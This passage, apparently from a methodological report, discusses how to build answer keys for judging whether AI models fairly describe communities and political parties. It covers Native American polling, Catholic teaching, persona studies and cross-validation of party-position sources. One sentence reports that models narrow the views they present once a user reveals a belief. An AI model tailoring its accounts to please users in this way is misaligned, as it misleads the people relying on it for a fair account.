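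The 2020 study differed from the Post's poll, taken several years earlier, in its wording, answer options, recruitment and interview method, so nobody can say how much each change affected the result. WUSA9, a Washington television station, also lists a 2019 online survey in which 68% of 500 respondents were not offended. That figure falls between the other results, which suggests that asking online makes some difference but doesn't isolate the effect. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to answer the same question by telephone or online.

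An AI that said "most Native Americans were not offended" would therefore be right by the 2016 answer key but wrong by the 2020 one. "Most were offended" would be wrong by both. It would be right if the tester counted only people with a tribal affiliation, 52% of whom were offended, though that is too close to half to be a safe majority. None of these results show that most Native Americans supported the name, because not being bothered by a name is different from wanting to keep it.

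### Who speaks for Native Americans

Tribes do have governments, which can adopt positions. The National Congress of American Indians, which advocates for tribal governments, says in *NCAI Condemns President Trump’s Call to Reinstate Harmful Mascot Imagery* (2025) that opposing such mascots has been one of its priorities since 1950. It bases its stance on unanimous resolutions that it says reflect the views of hundreds of tribal nations. President Trump had claimed that Native Americans wanted the old name back "in massive numbers".

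These resolutions show what organised tribes have decided better than any poll does. They don't show what individuals think, and they have a weaker claim to represent people outside the tribes. In the Post's poll, 56% of those who called themselves Native American were not enrolled in a tribe. A tester could restrict the group to enrolled members. Keene and colleagues (2023) did this in *Native voices on Native appropriation*, which studied written answers from 362 people about the wider use of Native imagery. The vast majority opposed that use. But a tester who restricts the group this way is also deciding who counts as Native American, and the people left out may disagree.

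Individual spokespeople contradict one another. Scripps News' *Descendants of chief who inspired 'Washington Redskins' logo seek return of former name* (2026) reports that the family of a Blackfeet chief wants the name and the logo restored. Peter Landeros, of the Pascua Yaqui Tribe, told Horney and Maske that the name is a racial slur and that the logo represents only "a handful of tribes". Both are authentic Native views, but neither the family nor Landeros has the authority to speak for Native Americans in general.

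Some activists reject polling as a way to settle the question. Amanda Blackhorse, a Diné campaigner, told the Native news outlet ICT that polls have no place in human rights issues and that the many people mascots have harmed are what matters. Similarly, according to *Washington Post conducts poll on Native views of racist mascot* (2016), the leaders of the Change the Mascot campaign read the 90% as proof of Native resilience and said it gave the league no licence to profit from a slur. In Adcock and Collier's terms, these are objections to the definition, and a bigger sample would not answer them. A tester can at least ask the AI separately what the National Congress's position is and what surveys of Native Americans have found.

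### A church with an official doctrine

Catholics, by contrast, have a church authority that can state official teaching. Pope Paul VI's encyclical *Humanae Vitae* rejected artificial contraception in 1968, and the Catechism repeats the ruling. Yet in a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of American Catholics called contraception morally wrong, as did 13% of those who went to Mass every week.

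"The Catholic Church opposes artificial contraception" is correct, but "American Catholics oppose contraception" is badly wrong, so the prompt has to specify whether it means the church or its members. Surveying more devout Catholics wouldn't make the second statement correct, at least if devotion is measured by weekly attendance, which changes the result by only five points.

A survey of lay Catholics can show that they dissent from the teaching, but not that the AI has misreported it. The teaching is still the church's own even if few members accept it. Unlike a party whose congress votes on its programme, the church doesn't claim to derive its authority from its members' agreement. Catholic theology gives weight to a "sense of the faithful", but the Vatican's International Theological Commission wrote in 2014 that this is not the same as majority opinion.

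### Models that answer as members of a group

For most communities, testers have used surveys as the key. The best-known early example is OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the spread of a model's answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by characteristics such as age, religion and income. The score was:

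Match = average over all questions of 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of ordered answer options, and *W* is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the group's. If a question has four options and *W* is 0.6, the match is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8.

By default, the models of that time gave answers that poorly matched the views of some groups, including Mormons, widowed people and those over 65. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but the models still matched some groups better than others. GlobalOpinionQA, built by Esin Durmus and colleagues in the same year, extended the approach to surveys from many countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers closer to those of people in that country, though the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes.

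Survey results can serve as the answer key only for groups with enough respondents. A national panel rarely has enough blind or Native American members to report on separately. Multiple-choice answers also can't show how a model talks when it speaks as a member of the group.

Wang and colleagues tested this with open questions, 3,200 participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then gave 100 answers to each question in the role of a member. The researchers used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

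Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per question for each group. When asked what it is like to be a member of the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of members in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per group, and the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 15 for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The effect disappeared when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

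Wang and colleagues think the training text is the cause. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. A model trained on such text picks up the group's reputation, much as an AI can match experts' placements of a party without information about its programme. When the researchers used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the model's answers usually moved closer to those of group members.

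They also found that the models' answers were less varied than the members' own on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to each question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they". Making the models' word choice more random didn't solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

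The counts show how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, and the six measures overlap, so 27 out of 48 is fairly weak evidence. The models are also old, though the researchers expect the problem to last as long as models learn by predicting online text, and the 2025 simulations of party supporters were still less varied than real people. The comparison with outsiders is worth repeating on newer models, because an answer key made only of members' answers can't show whether a model that gets them wrong is repeating what outsiders think.

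### Asking members whether they recognise themselves

A tester can show members the AI's account and ask whether it expresses their view, instead of compiling an answer key. This requires no official programme or spokesperson. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of it in 2011, the "ideological Turing test", in which someone argues for a position they reject and real supporters try to tell the imitation from genuine support. As *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) explains, the ordinary Turing test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. Caplan's version is harder to pass because the judges hold the view being imitated.

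The pass mark should be the rate at which judges accept real members, because members don't always convince one another. If judges accept 70% of real Catholics as Catholic, an AI that they accept 68% of the time has done nearly as well as a real member. But an AI could pass every time by repeating one convincing answer, even if the group is divided, so the judges need to see sets of answers as well as single ones.

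In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans directly about their own views. Each participant wrote down their views on three of 60 contested questions and rated replies from eight models, from 1 to 5, on how far "your perspective" was represented. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used those votes to group people by viewpoint. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it gave its reply an average rating of at least 4.

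The models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored about 17%, and taking the best of all eight replies for each viewpoint would have scored about 69%. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, so a reply that covered two of them would score 33%, even if two thirds of participants held one or the other.

Sorting people by their votes avoids disputes over who belongs to a community, but the resulting groups are not communities. Some are also very small. About 60 people rated each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them would be represented by about three people's ratings. A low score also doesn't show that a model described anyone wrongly, because the models were answering a question and were not told to describe every side.

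Ratings depend heavily on how participants understand "represented". Someone who finds their view in one paragraph of a balanced reply may rate the reply 5 because it includes their view, or 2 because the rest of the reply contradicts it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem with an AI judge that predicted the ratings. The judge's original instructions asked whether a user would feel that the whole reply represented their view, so the researchers changed them to reward a reply that included the view among others. A tester who wants to measure inclusion should ask participants whether the reply includes their view.

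### What recognition can miss

People may say that an account represents them because they like it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI replies on 20 divisive issues. Their answers on whether they approved of a reply, whether it was fair and whether it included their own view, among other questions, were strongly correlated, and the researchers conclude that the ratings mostly capture a single attitude of approval. People may instead approve of a reply because it includes their view, and the ratings alone can't show which came first. Approval was less than 10% lower for replies that gave both sides than for replies that took the participant's side, so participants weren't simply rewarding agreement.

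A model can also adjust its answers to please the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered a narrower range of views once the user revealed a belief. If a tester tells the model who will judge its account, a high rating may show only that the model wrote what the judges wanted to read. The tester should therefore have the model finish its account before telling it anything about the judges.

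People also readily accept vague statements as descriptions of themselves. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, and on average they rated it about 4.3 out of 5 as a description of themselves. Members of almost any group would probably be as ready to accept "This community wants respect and a fair chance for its children". A tester can check for this problem by showing members accounts of other groups with the names removed. If members of one church accept a description of a rival church as readily as a description of their own, their acceptance is very weak evidence that either description is accurate.

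People who check an AI's list for their own view may not notice views it invented for others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two measures for this reason. Coverage is the share of real views that the model listed, and validity is the share of the views it listed that are real. Suppose a community holds five views, and an AI lists eight, of which four are real. Its coverage is 80% (4/5), but its validity is only 50% (4/8). Most members would still find their own view on the list and be satisfied. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) scores draft compromises by how many factions of simulated lawmakers feel represented, and notes that longer texts could likewise inflate coverage.

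Finally, members can reject a true account. A Native American who never minded the team's name might not feel represented by the sentence "Tribal organisations opposed it for decades". Members are the best judges of whether an AI has put their own view fairly, but claims about what an organisation decided, or how many people agree with it, need checking against resolutions and surveys.

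## How far the sources agree

All sources of party positions contain errors, and there is no perfect record to check them against, so political scientists compare the sources with one another, which they call cross-validation. They have found that sources usually agree on which of two parties is further left, agree less on how far left each one is, and hardly agree at all on whether a party has moved since the last election.

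### What agreement can show

The case for cross-validation is that separate sources are unlikely to contain the same errors. A coder who misreads a manifesto doesn't affect how the party's legislators answer a survey. If the manifesto score and the survey still put the party in the same place, both are probably roughly right. As Marks and colleagues explain, this reasoning assumes that each source is partly valid and partly wrong, that some of its errors are random, and that its systematic errors differ from those of the other sources.

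Researchers usually measure agreement between two sources with a correlation, which is 1 when their scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no such pattern. Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources draw on the same information. Experts read manifestos, and they follow the same news as voters.

Two sources can agree more but be less accurate if they share a bias. Suppose the true positions of a set of parties have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4, and each source adds its own random errors with a variance of 2. The sources then correlate at 4/6, or 0.67, with each other and at 0.82 with the truth. If both sources also share a bias that is unrelated to the true positions and has a variance of 4, their correlation with each other rises to 8/10, or 0.80, but their correlation with the truth falls to 0.63.

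Marks and colleagues looked for shared errors in four sources on parties' positions on European integration: experts, voters, manifestos and legislators' descriptions of their own party. They predicted each source's scores from the other three and counted the difference as that source's error. Across 65 parties, the sizes of the expert and manifesto errors correlated at 0.38, and both were largest for parties on the far left and far right. Some parties are evidently hard to place by any method. But the calculation ignored the direction of the errors, so it doesn't show whether experts and manifesto coders misplaced parties in the same direction, which would inflate their agreement.

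The four sources had a lot in common, with a single underlying factor accounting for 74% of the variation in their scores. Experts' scores matched this factor best, so Marks and colleagues concluded that experts were the most valid source. That is plausible, but experts might have matched it best even if they were not the most valid source, because someone who combines manifestos, news reports and politicians' statements will tend to be close to what those sources have in common.

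### Telling parties apart

Most comparisons test whether two sources distinguish between parties in the same way. *A Problem with Empirical Studies of Party Policy Shifts* (Adams, Bernardi and colleagues, 2018) compared experts, voters and manifestos in Europe from 1999 to 2014. *Three sides of the same coin* (Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues, 2023) checked the party positions in EU and I, the questionnaire for European elections, against experts and manifestos.

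Newspapers are another source. Helbling and Tresch (2011), in *Measuring party positions and issue salience from media coverage*, used two datasets in which coders recorded what newspapers reported each party saying about Europe. In one, coders reduced every sentence to an actor, an issue and a direction. A party that backed a European constitution but rejected Turkish membership had made two statements, one for and one against. A party's position was the average of its statements.

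| Sources compared | Subject | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and voters | Left–right | 0.93 | Adams and colleagues |
| Experts and legislators | Europe | 0.87 | Marks and colleagues |
| Experts and manifestos | Europe | 0.78 | Marks and colleagues |
| Experts and EU and I | Three dimensions | 0.75–0.76 | Ferreira da Silva and colleagues |
| Manifestos and newspapers | Europe | 0.65–0.72 | Helbling and Tresch |
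| Experts and newspapers | Europe | 0.59–0.71 | Helbling and Tresch |
| Voters and manifestos | Europe | 0.60 | Marks and colleagues |
| Manifestos and EU and I | Three dimensions | 0.43–0.55 | Ferreira da Silva and colleagues |
| Voters and newspapers | Europe | 0.40–0.48 | Helbling and Tresch |

All the correlations are positive, and most are strong enough to separate a socialist party from a conservative one. They come from different countries and years, so small differences between rows mean little.

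The match between manifestos and EU and I is weak partly because the comparison used so few statements. To cover 2009, 2014 and 2019 consistently, the researchers kept only the statements that appeared in all three years, which left two on economic policy. Those two were too general to separate the radical left from social democrats, a distinction the experts made. When the researchers used every available statement, EU and I agreed better with both other sources.

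*Three sides of the same coin* found that the gap between EU and I's placements and the experts' was significantly smaller for parties that had helped to place themselves. No other characteristic tested was significantly related to the gap. These parties may have corrected the coders' mistakes, or parties with clear positions may have been more willing to take part. EU and I's coders are themselves experts, so their agreement with the experts is less impressive than agreement between unrelated sources would be.

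Helbling and Tresch conclude that the press does not distort party positions, provided that researchers leave out editorials and journalists' own arguments. The correlations can't establish this, because if newspapers made every party sound slightly more hostile to Europe than it was, the order of the parties and the correlations would stay the same.

Helbling and Tresch's sources disagreed far more about salience. The attention each party gave to Europe in newspaper reports correlated at only 0.19 with experts' estimates, and at −0.07 with the share of its manifesto on the subject. Experts and manifestos agreed reasonably well (0.62). Helbling and Tresch suggest that parties may change their emphasis after writing their manifestos to respond to rivals and events, or that editors may choose different topics from the ones parties would prefer. In either case, a tester who asks which issues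 a party cares about needs to specify where and when it showed that concern.

Two sources can also correlate well across many countries yet agree poorly on particular parties. In *Estimating party policy positions* (2006), Benoit and Laver compared their own expert survey with the Manifesto Project's left–right scores and found some agreement, but also many inconsistencies, both between countries and among parties in the same country.

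### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When sources disagree about a party, rereading the original documents can show why. Marks and colleagues did this for the parties on which experts and manifesto scores were furthest apart. One was the Vlaams Blok, a Flemish nationalist party that wanted independence. The Manifesto Project's data contained no negative statements about European integration from the party's 1995 manifesto, but Marks and colleagues counted 1,037 words against integration and 604 in favour. Eight of nine experts had placed the party on the sceptical side. The data contained no negative statements from any of the ten Belgian parties, which points to a problem with the coding rather than with this manifesto.

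The opposite problem arose with Ireland's Progressive Democrats. In the data, their 1997 manifesto had slightly more negative than positive statements about Europe, yet all six experts scored the party's support for Europe at 6 or 7 out of 7. The party had campaigned for every European treaty put to a referendum. In its manifesto, it judged European policies by their effect on the Irish economy, and some of the resulting complaints about fishing quotas and farm subsidies could look like opposition to integration.

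The third case was Germany's post-communist PDS. Its manifesto had many more favourable than unfavourable statements about Europe, while experts and voters considered the party sceptical. The party's legislators seemed to support the manifesto score, rating their party's support for a common currency at 7.2 out of 10 on average. But when the same survey asked for their own views on unifying Europe, their average was among the most sceptical tenth of parties. Their answers about the currency disagreed with the experts' scores mainly because the questions were different.

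The PDS was deeply divided over Europe, and moderates drafted its manifesto. Marks and colleagues found that, in general, manifestos matched the other sources less well for divided parties, while experts placed divided parties about as accurately as united ones.

### Right order, wrong level

A correlation shows whether two sources space parties out in the same pattern, but not whether they give them the same scores. If *c* is the covariance (the average product of the two sources' deviations from their own means) and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, then:

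Correlation = *c* / (*s*₁ × *s*₂)

The concordance correlation also takes account of differences in level. With *m*₁ and *m*₂ as the two means, it is:

Concordance = 2*c* / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

It reaches 1 only if every party gets the same score from both sources. The four invented parties below have positions from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

| Party | Legislators | Source A | Source B |
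|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Blue | 7 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Black | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Correlation with legislators | – | 1 | 1 |
| Concordance with legislators | – | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Both sources rank the parties correctly and correlate perfectly with the legislators' scores. Source A scores every party one point too high, a small error compared with the differences between the parties. Source B places the parties too close to the middle, so the Red Party looks moderate even though its legislators are close to the far left. For Source B, *c* is 2.5, the variances are 10 and 0.625, and the means are equal, so the concordance is 5/10.625, or 0.47.

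The concordance divided by the correlation gives a correction factor, which is 1 when two sources have the same mean and spread. Random scatter lowers the correlation, while a systematic difference in level lowers the correction factor.

Ecker and colleagues used concordance to compare experts and manifestos with a third source, the IntUne survey of European legislators. About 1,400 members of parliament answered it in early 2007 and about 1,100 in late 2009. They placed themselves on a left–right scale and on a scale for European integration, and the researchers averaged the answers by party. The expert scores came from the Chapel Hill surveys of 2006 and 2010. For manifestos, the researchers calculated log ratios of right to left statements, and of statements for and against European integration. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

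| Compared with legislators' self-placements | Correlation | Correction factor | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right: experts | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Left–right: manifestos | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| European integration: experts | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| European integration: manifestos | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The left–right results cover 128 cases, and the results on Europe cover 110. On left–right, the experts' scores were at almost exactly the same level as the legislators', and the small remaining disagreement was mostly random. The manifesto scores had more scatter and also differed systematically from the legislators' scores, much as Source B does. They matched the legislators' scores for moderate parties but were more moderate than the legislators' scores for parties at both ends.

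Problems with the documents explain only part of this. Scores that the Manifesto Project had estimated without a document matched worst, and were about 12 points further from the legislators' answers than scores from a party's own manifesto. But extreme parties still looked too moderate after the researchers allowed for the type of document.

The conversion to a 0–100 scale might also have contributed. Ecker and colleagues set the ends of the scale at the most extreme manifesto scores in their data, so one very unusual manifesto would have pushed all the others towards the middle. However, their main findings were the same when they used a different scale with fixed end points.

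Ecker and colleagues suggest that the sources differ because some are more strategic than others. A party writes its manifesto to win votes, although its record and its activists limit how far it can change its image. Legislators who answer an anonymous survey when no election is near have less reason to present the party favourably, and independent experts have none. Left–right was the dominant dimension of competition, so parties had the most to gain by adjusting their image on it. Manifestos were the most moderate source, which is consistent with this explanation.

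The explanation fits manifestos better than the other two sources. It implies that experts should place parties further from the centre than legislators do, but their placements hardly differed (the correction factor was 0.99). Coding errors could also explain the moderate manifesto scores, because they mostly move extreme parties towards the centre, as experts' errors do. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a party's efforts to look moderate from a coder's mistakes.

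On European integration, neither experts nor manifestos were clearly better. Both often rated parties as strongly favourable when their legislators were only moderately so, and both missed differences among pro-European parties. This contradicts Marks and colleagues, who had found experts the best source on Europe. Ecker and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of log ratios and of manifestos written for European elections. The choice of manifesto may matter less than they suggest, since they reached the same overall conclusions with national manifestos. The legislators in the two studies also answered different questions. One group was asked about their party's position on the currency, and the other about their own position on integration.

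The comparison is somewhat reassuring about surveys of politicians, which often have low response rates. Survey results for parties where few legislators responded matched the other sources no worse than results for other parties. On left–right position, agreement with experts was slightly worse for parties with higher response rates.

### A single issue

Left–right scores combine many policies, so errors on individual ones can cancel out. *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration* (Ruedin and Morales, 2017) examined immigration alone, using 283 manifestos from eight Western European countries between 1993 and 2013. It scored the manifestos with several methods and compared the results with scores from a pool of expert surveys.

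| Method | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Coders rate every sentence about immigration | 0.86 |
| Coders answer 19 questions about the manifesto | 0.84 |
| A computer counts favourable and unfavourable keywords | 0.44 |
| Share of the manifesto about immigration | 0.42 |
| Wordfish | 0.32 |
| Wordscores, which compares word counts with texts of known position | 0.27 |
| Manifesto Project categories | 0.21 |

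People who read the manifestos with immigration in mind agreed closely with experts, so the documents contained the information. The Manifesto Project's categories did worst because they mix immigrants with other minorities and concern national ways of life more than immigration policy. They did worse even than measuring how much of a manifesto was about immigration. An answer key on immigration that relied on those categories would therefore be poor even if the coders had made no mistakes. The Project has since added narrower codes for immigrants.

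The coders might have agreed with experts because they recognised the parties and relied on their reputations. To discourage this, the researchers made the coders who answered the 19 questions copy out passages as evidence, and the researchers found no significant coder bias. They gave no score to the 16 manifestos that never mentioned immigration. Experts can still score a party that has said nothing about immigration, and Ruedin and Morales think they probably guess from its general ideology. The high correlations are therefore little evidence of how well coders and experts would agree on such parties.

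The two best methods also disagreed in a predictable way. Suppose a party's manifesto repeatedly demands action against illegal immigration and mentions once that the country needs more foreign engineers. Rating every sentence makes the party look hostile to immigration, because most of the sentences are hostile. The 19 questions give each topic equal weight, so the two positions cancel out and the party scores in the centre. Either result could be correct, depending on whether the tester wants to measure what the party emphasises or the overall balance of its policies.

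The sources agreed less on parties' exact positions than the correlations suggest. Experts put a cluster of parties at the most anti-immigration end of the scale, while the 19 questions spread the same parties out. Ruedin's *Obtaining Party Positions on Immigration in Switzerland*, a smaller comparison covering the country's five largest parties, also found that most methods put the parties in the same order but tended to differ on their exact positions.

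### Whether a party has moved

Sources that agree well about where parties stand can still disagree almost completely about how those positions have changed. Adams and colleagues calculated how far each party had moved between elections according to experts, voters and manifestos. Their full data include 184 changes on European integration and 94 on the left–right scale.

| Sources compared | Subject | Correlation of positions | Correlation of changes |
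|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and voters | Left–right | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Experts and manifestos | Left–right | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Voters and manifestos | Left–right | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Experts and voters | Europe | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Experts and manifestos | Europe | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Voters and manifestos | Europe | 0.70 | 0.08 |

None of the correlations between changes in party position is statistically distinguishable from zero. When experts record a party moving left, its manifesto score is almost as likely to have moved right as left.

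The main reason is a statistical effect called attenuation, in which random errors weaken a correlation. In this context, reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences rather than random error:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of source 1 × reliability of source 2)

Suppose parties' true positions on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and two sources each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each source's reliability is 2.2² / (2.2² + 0.2²), or 0.99, so their scores correlate at 0.99.

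A measured change between two elections is the difference between two scores, so it contains the errors of both and has twice the error variance. If the parties' true movements have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the reliability of the measured changes is 0.1² / (0.1² + 2 × 0.2²), or 0.11. The two sources' changes then correlate at only 0.11, although both sources are as accurate as before.

Real parties seem to move little compared with the distances between them. According to experts, the typical left–right spread within a country was 2.28 points, and the average party moved 0.26 points between the last two elections in the data. The corresponding figures for voters were 2.11 and 0.30. In the invented example, the average measured change would be about 0.24 points, and most of that would be error.

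Attenuation may not be the whole explanation. If the true movements in the example had a standard deviation of 0.3, the changes would correlate at 0.53, far more than Adams and colleagues found. Either real movements were very small, or the sources measured different kinds of change. A party could rewrite its manifesto without voters noticing, or a new leader could make it seem more moderate while its programme stayed the same. Adams and colleagues leave open whether some measures are seriously flawed or whether they capture different aspects of a party's position. They also had to estimate expert scores for years between surveys, which could have smoothed out some real changes.

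This makes it harder to interpret McDonald and colleagues' finding that manifestos record party movements while expert scores change little. In the data used by Adams and colleagues, the average change in a party's left–right score was nearly half the typical spread between parties for manifestos and about a ninth for experts. Manifestos may reflect real changes that experts miss, or their scores may contain more random error. Findings on whether experts notice movement are also mixed. Marks and colleagues found that experts placed parties less accurately on Europe when the parties had been changing position, but Ecker and colleagues found that experts agreed slightly more with legislators about a party's left–right position when its manifesto had shifted.

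Errors that stay the same over time matter less, because a source that misplaces a party can still correctly measure how the party has moved. If experts always put a party one point too far right, subtracting one year's score from another removes the error.

Adams and colleagues recommend checking any finding about change in parties' positions against several sources, or choosing the source that fits the question. Voters' placements of parties make sense for studying how voters react to a party's movement, and manifestos for studying whether governments do what they promised. Comparing elections further apart also helps, because parties have more time to move while the errors stay the same size. Researchers can also ask experts directly whether a party has changed, instead of subtracting one year's score from another.

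The same problem can arise within a single year if the parties are close together. Suppose two equally reliable sources correlate at 0.95 for parties whose true positions have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.66 for parties whose true positions have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. This may partly explain why measures of US candidates' ideology separated Democrats from Republicans well but agreed poorly within each party.

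## Scoring an AI when the sources disagree

Human sources of party positions agree only partly, so the same AI answers can match one source closely and another poorly. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how large this difference can be. They gave GPT-3.5 the names of two European parties at a time, with their countries and a year, and asked which party was more right-wing. The model had no manifesto or other document to read. They asked about each pair seven times and kept the most common answer.

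They then calculated positions with a Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches:

P(A is more right-wing than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

Here *a* and *b* are the two parties' positions. The language model should pick A 73% of the time if A is one point to the right of B, and 95% of the time if A is three points to the right.

The table shows how closely these positions correlated with three answer keys, according to Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues' *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*. It also includes results for GPT-4o, a stronger model that did the same task.

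| Key | GPT-3.5, 1979–2019 | GPT-3.5, 2009 | GPT-4o, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Voters | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Manifestos | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o placed parties clearly better than its predecessor when compared with the experts' placements, but no better when compared with the manifesto scores.

Di Leo and colleagues think the models pick up a party's reputation, which also shapes what experts and voters think of it. But the manifesto scores depend on a formula as well as on the documents. When the researchers calculated positions from the same manifesto codes using another published method, GPT-3.5 matched the results almost as well as it matched the experts. The low correlations may therefore be due more to the standard left–right index than to what the parties wrote.

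### Greener than the experts

A model can also read the manifestos and still disagree with experts. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) gave 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model scored every relevant sentence from 0 to 5 for its support for environmental protection and for climate policy. The researchers averaged the scores and, for 25 parties, compared them with expert ratings from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, converted to the same scale.

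| | Environment | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with experts | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Average difference (models minus experts) | +0.74 | +0.83 |
| Average size of the error | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Parties within one standard deviation of the experts' mean | 57% | 39% |

The models ranked the parties in nearly the same order as the experts but rated them greener. The two middle rows of the table imply that over 90% of the total error came from parties that the models rated greener than the experts did.

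Corti and Siraj think the scores differ mainly because what parties have done differs from what their manifestos promise, and experts consider both. If they are right, both sets of scores could be accurate.

Part of the difference must have another cause, because its size depended on which model was used. On climate it ranged from 0.51 to 1.12 points, although all three models had the same sentences. The averaging may also have contributed, because it ignored sentences on other subjects. A party that mentioned the climate once, favourably, could therefore look as committed as one that gave it a chapter. The scales also differed, because the one the models used had no neutral midpoint. The models were told to give neutral sentences a 0, and following that instruction literally would have made parties look less green.

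The models also saw each party's name and its group in the European Parliament, but were told not to use them. Knowing a party's reputation would have moved the models' scores closer to the experts', so it can't easily explain why the models' scores were greener. It could explain why the models and the experts put the parties in such a similar order. Corti and Siraj plan to repeat the test without the names. Comparing parties that have governed with parties that never have would also help, because experts have less of a record to compare with the promises of parties that have never governed.

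### What manifestos leave out

In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case of a difference that comes from the documents. Three models summarised each of 235 manifestos on six issues, then scored the summaries from 1 to 7. For most issues, the average scores correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92.

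The match was much worse for decentralisation, meaning how much power should move from national to regional or local government. Experts placed parties across the whole scale, but almost every manifesto favoured decentralisation and hardly any opposed it. The Manifesto Project's human coders had found the same imbalance. Parties that want more central control apparently don't say so in their manifestos. An AI that reported the manifesto accurately would therefore lose marks when scored against the experts' placements.

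Salience produces larger disagreements than position. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro read 246 manifestos and divide a fixed budget of importance among the same six issues. Its scores correlated with experts' ratings at 0.48 on average. The correlation rose to 0.63 for the 72 manifestos where the researchers could convert the experts' ratings to the same kind of budget. (The paper prints identical correlations, issue by issue, for the Manifesto Project's scores, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.)

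Gemini and the Manifesto Project's scores both gave economic and social policy more weight than the experts did. Benoit and Laver suggest that manifestos routinely discuss these subjects at length, whatever the party's real priorities. They conclude that researchers need to think harder about which benchmark is right. The manifesto seems the better answer key for testing what a party emphasised in its campaign, while experts are the better source on what the party would fight for in coalition talks.

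### The limit set by an imperfect key

Errors in the key lower the score of a good model even when everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose a test has only yes-or-no questions. If the key is right with probability *k*, the model is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

Expected score = *km* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*)

If the answer key is right 80% of the time, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 77%, and a perfect model scores 80%. A model that copies the key's source scores 100%, although it is wrong about the party on a fifth of the questions.

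An imperfect answer key also brings models' scores closer together. A model that is right 85% of the time would score 71%, and a real difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to 6.

Copying only some of the key's errors can be enough to change the ranking. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and a model makes 15 errors, 10 of them on those 20 questions. The model matches the key on 75 questions that both get right and 10 that both get wrong, so it scores 85%. It would beat the model that is right 95% of the time but makes independent errors.

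A tester who knows the key's accuracy can reverse the formula:

Model's accuracy = (score − (1 − *k*)) / (2*k* − 1)

The share of the key's answers that are correct, *k*, is hard to determine. A score of 77% implies a model accuracy of 95% if *k* is 80%, but 84% if *k* is 90%. The value of *k* also depends on what the test is meant to measure. For example, the Wahl-O-Mat answers used by Dalerci and colleagues have a higher *k* for what parties told voters than for what they would do in government.

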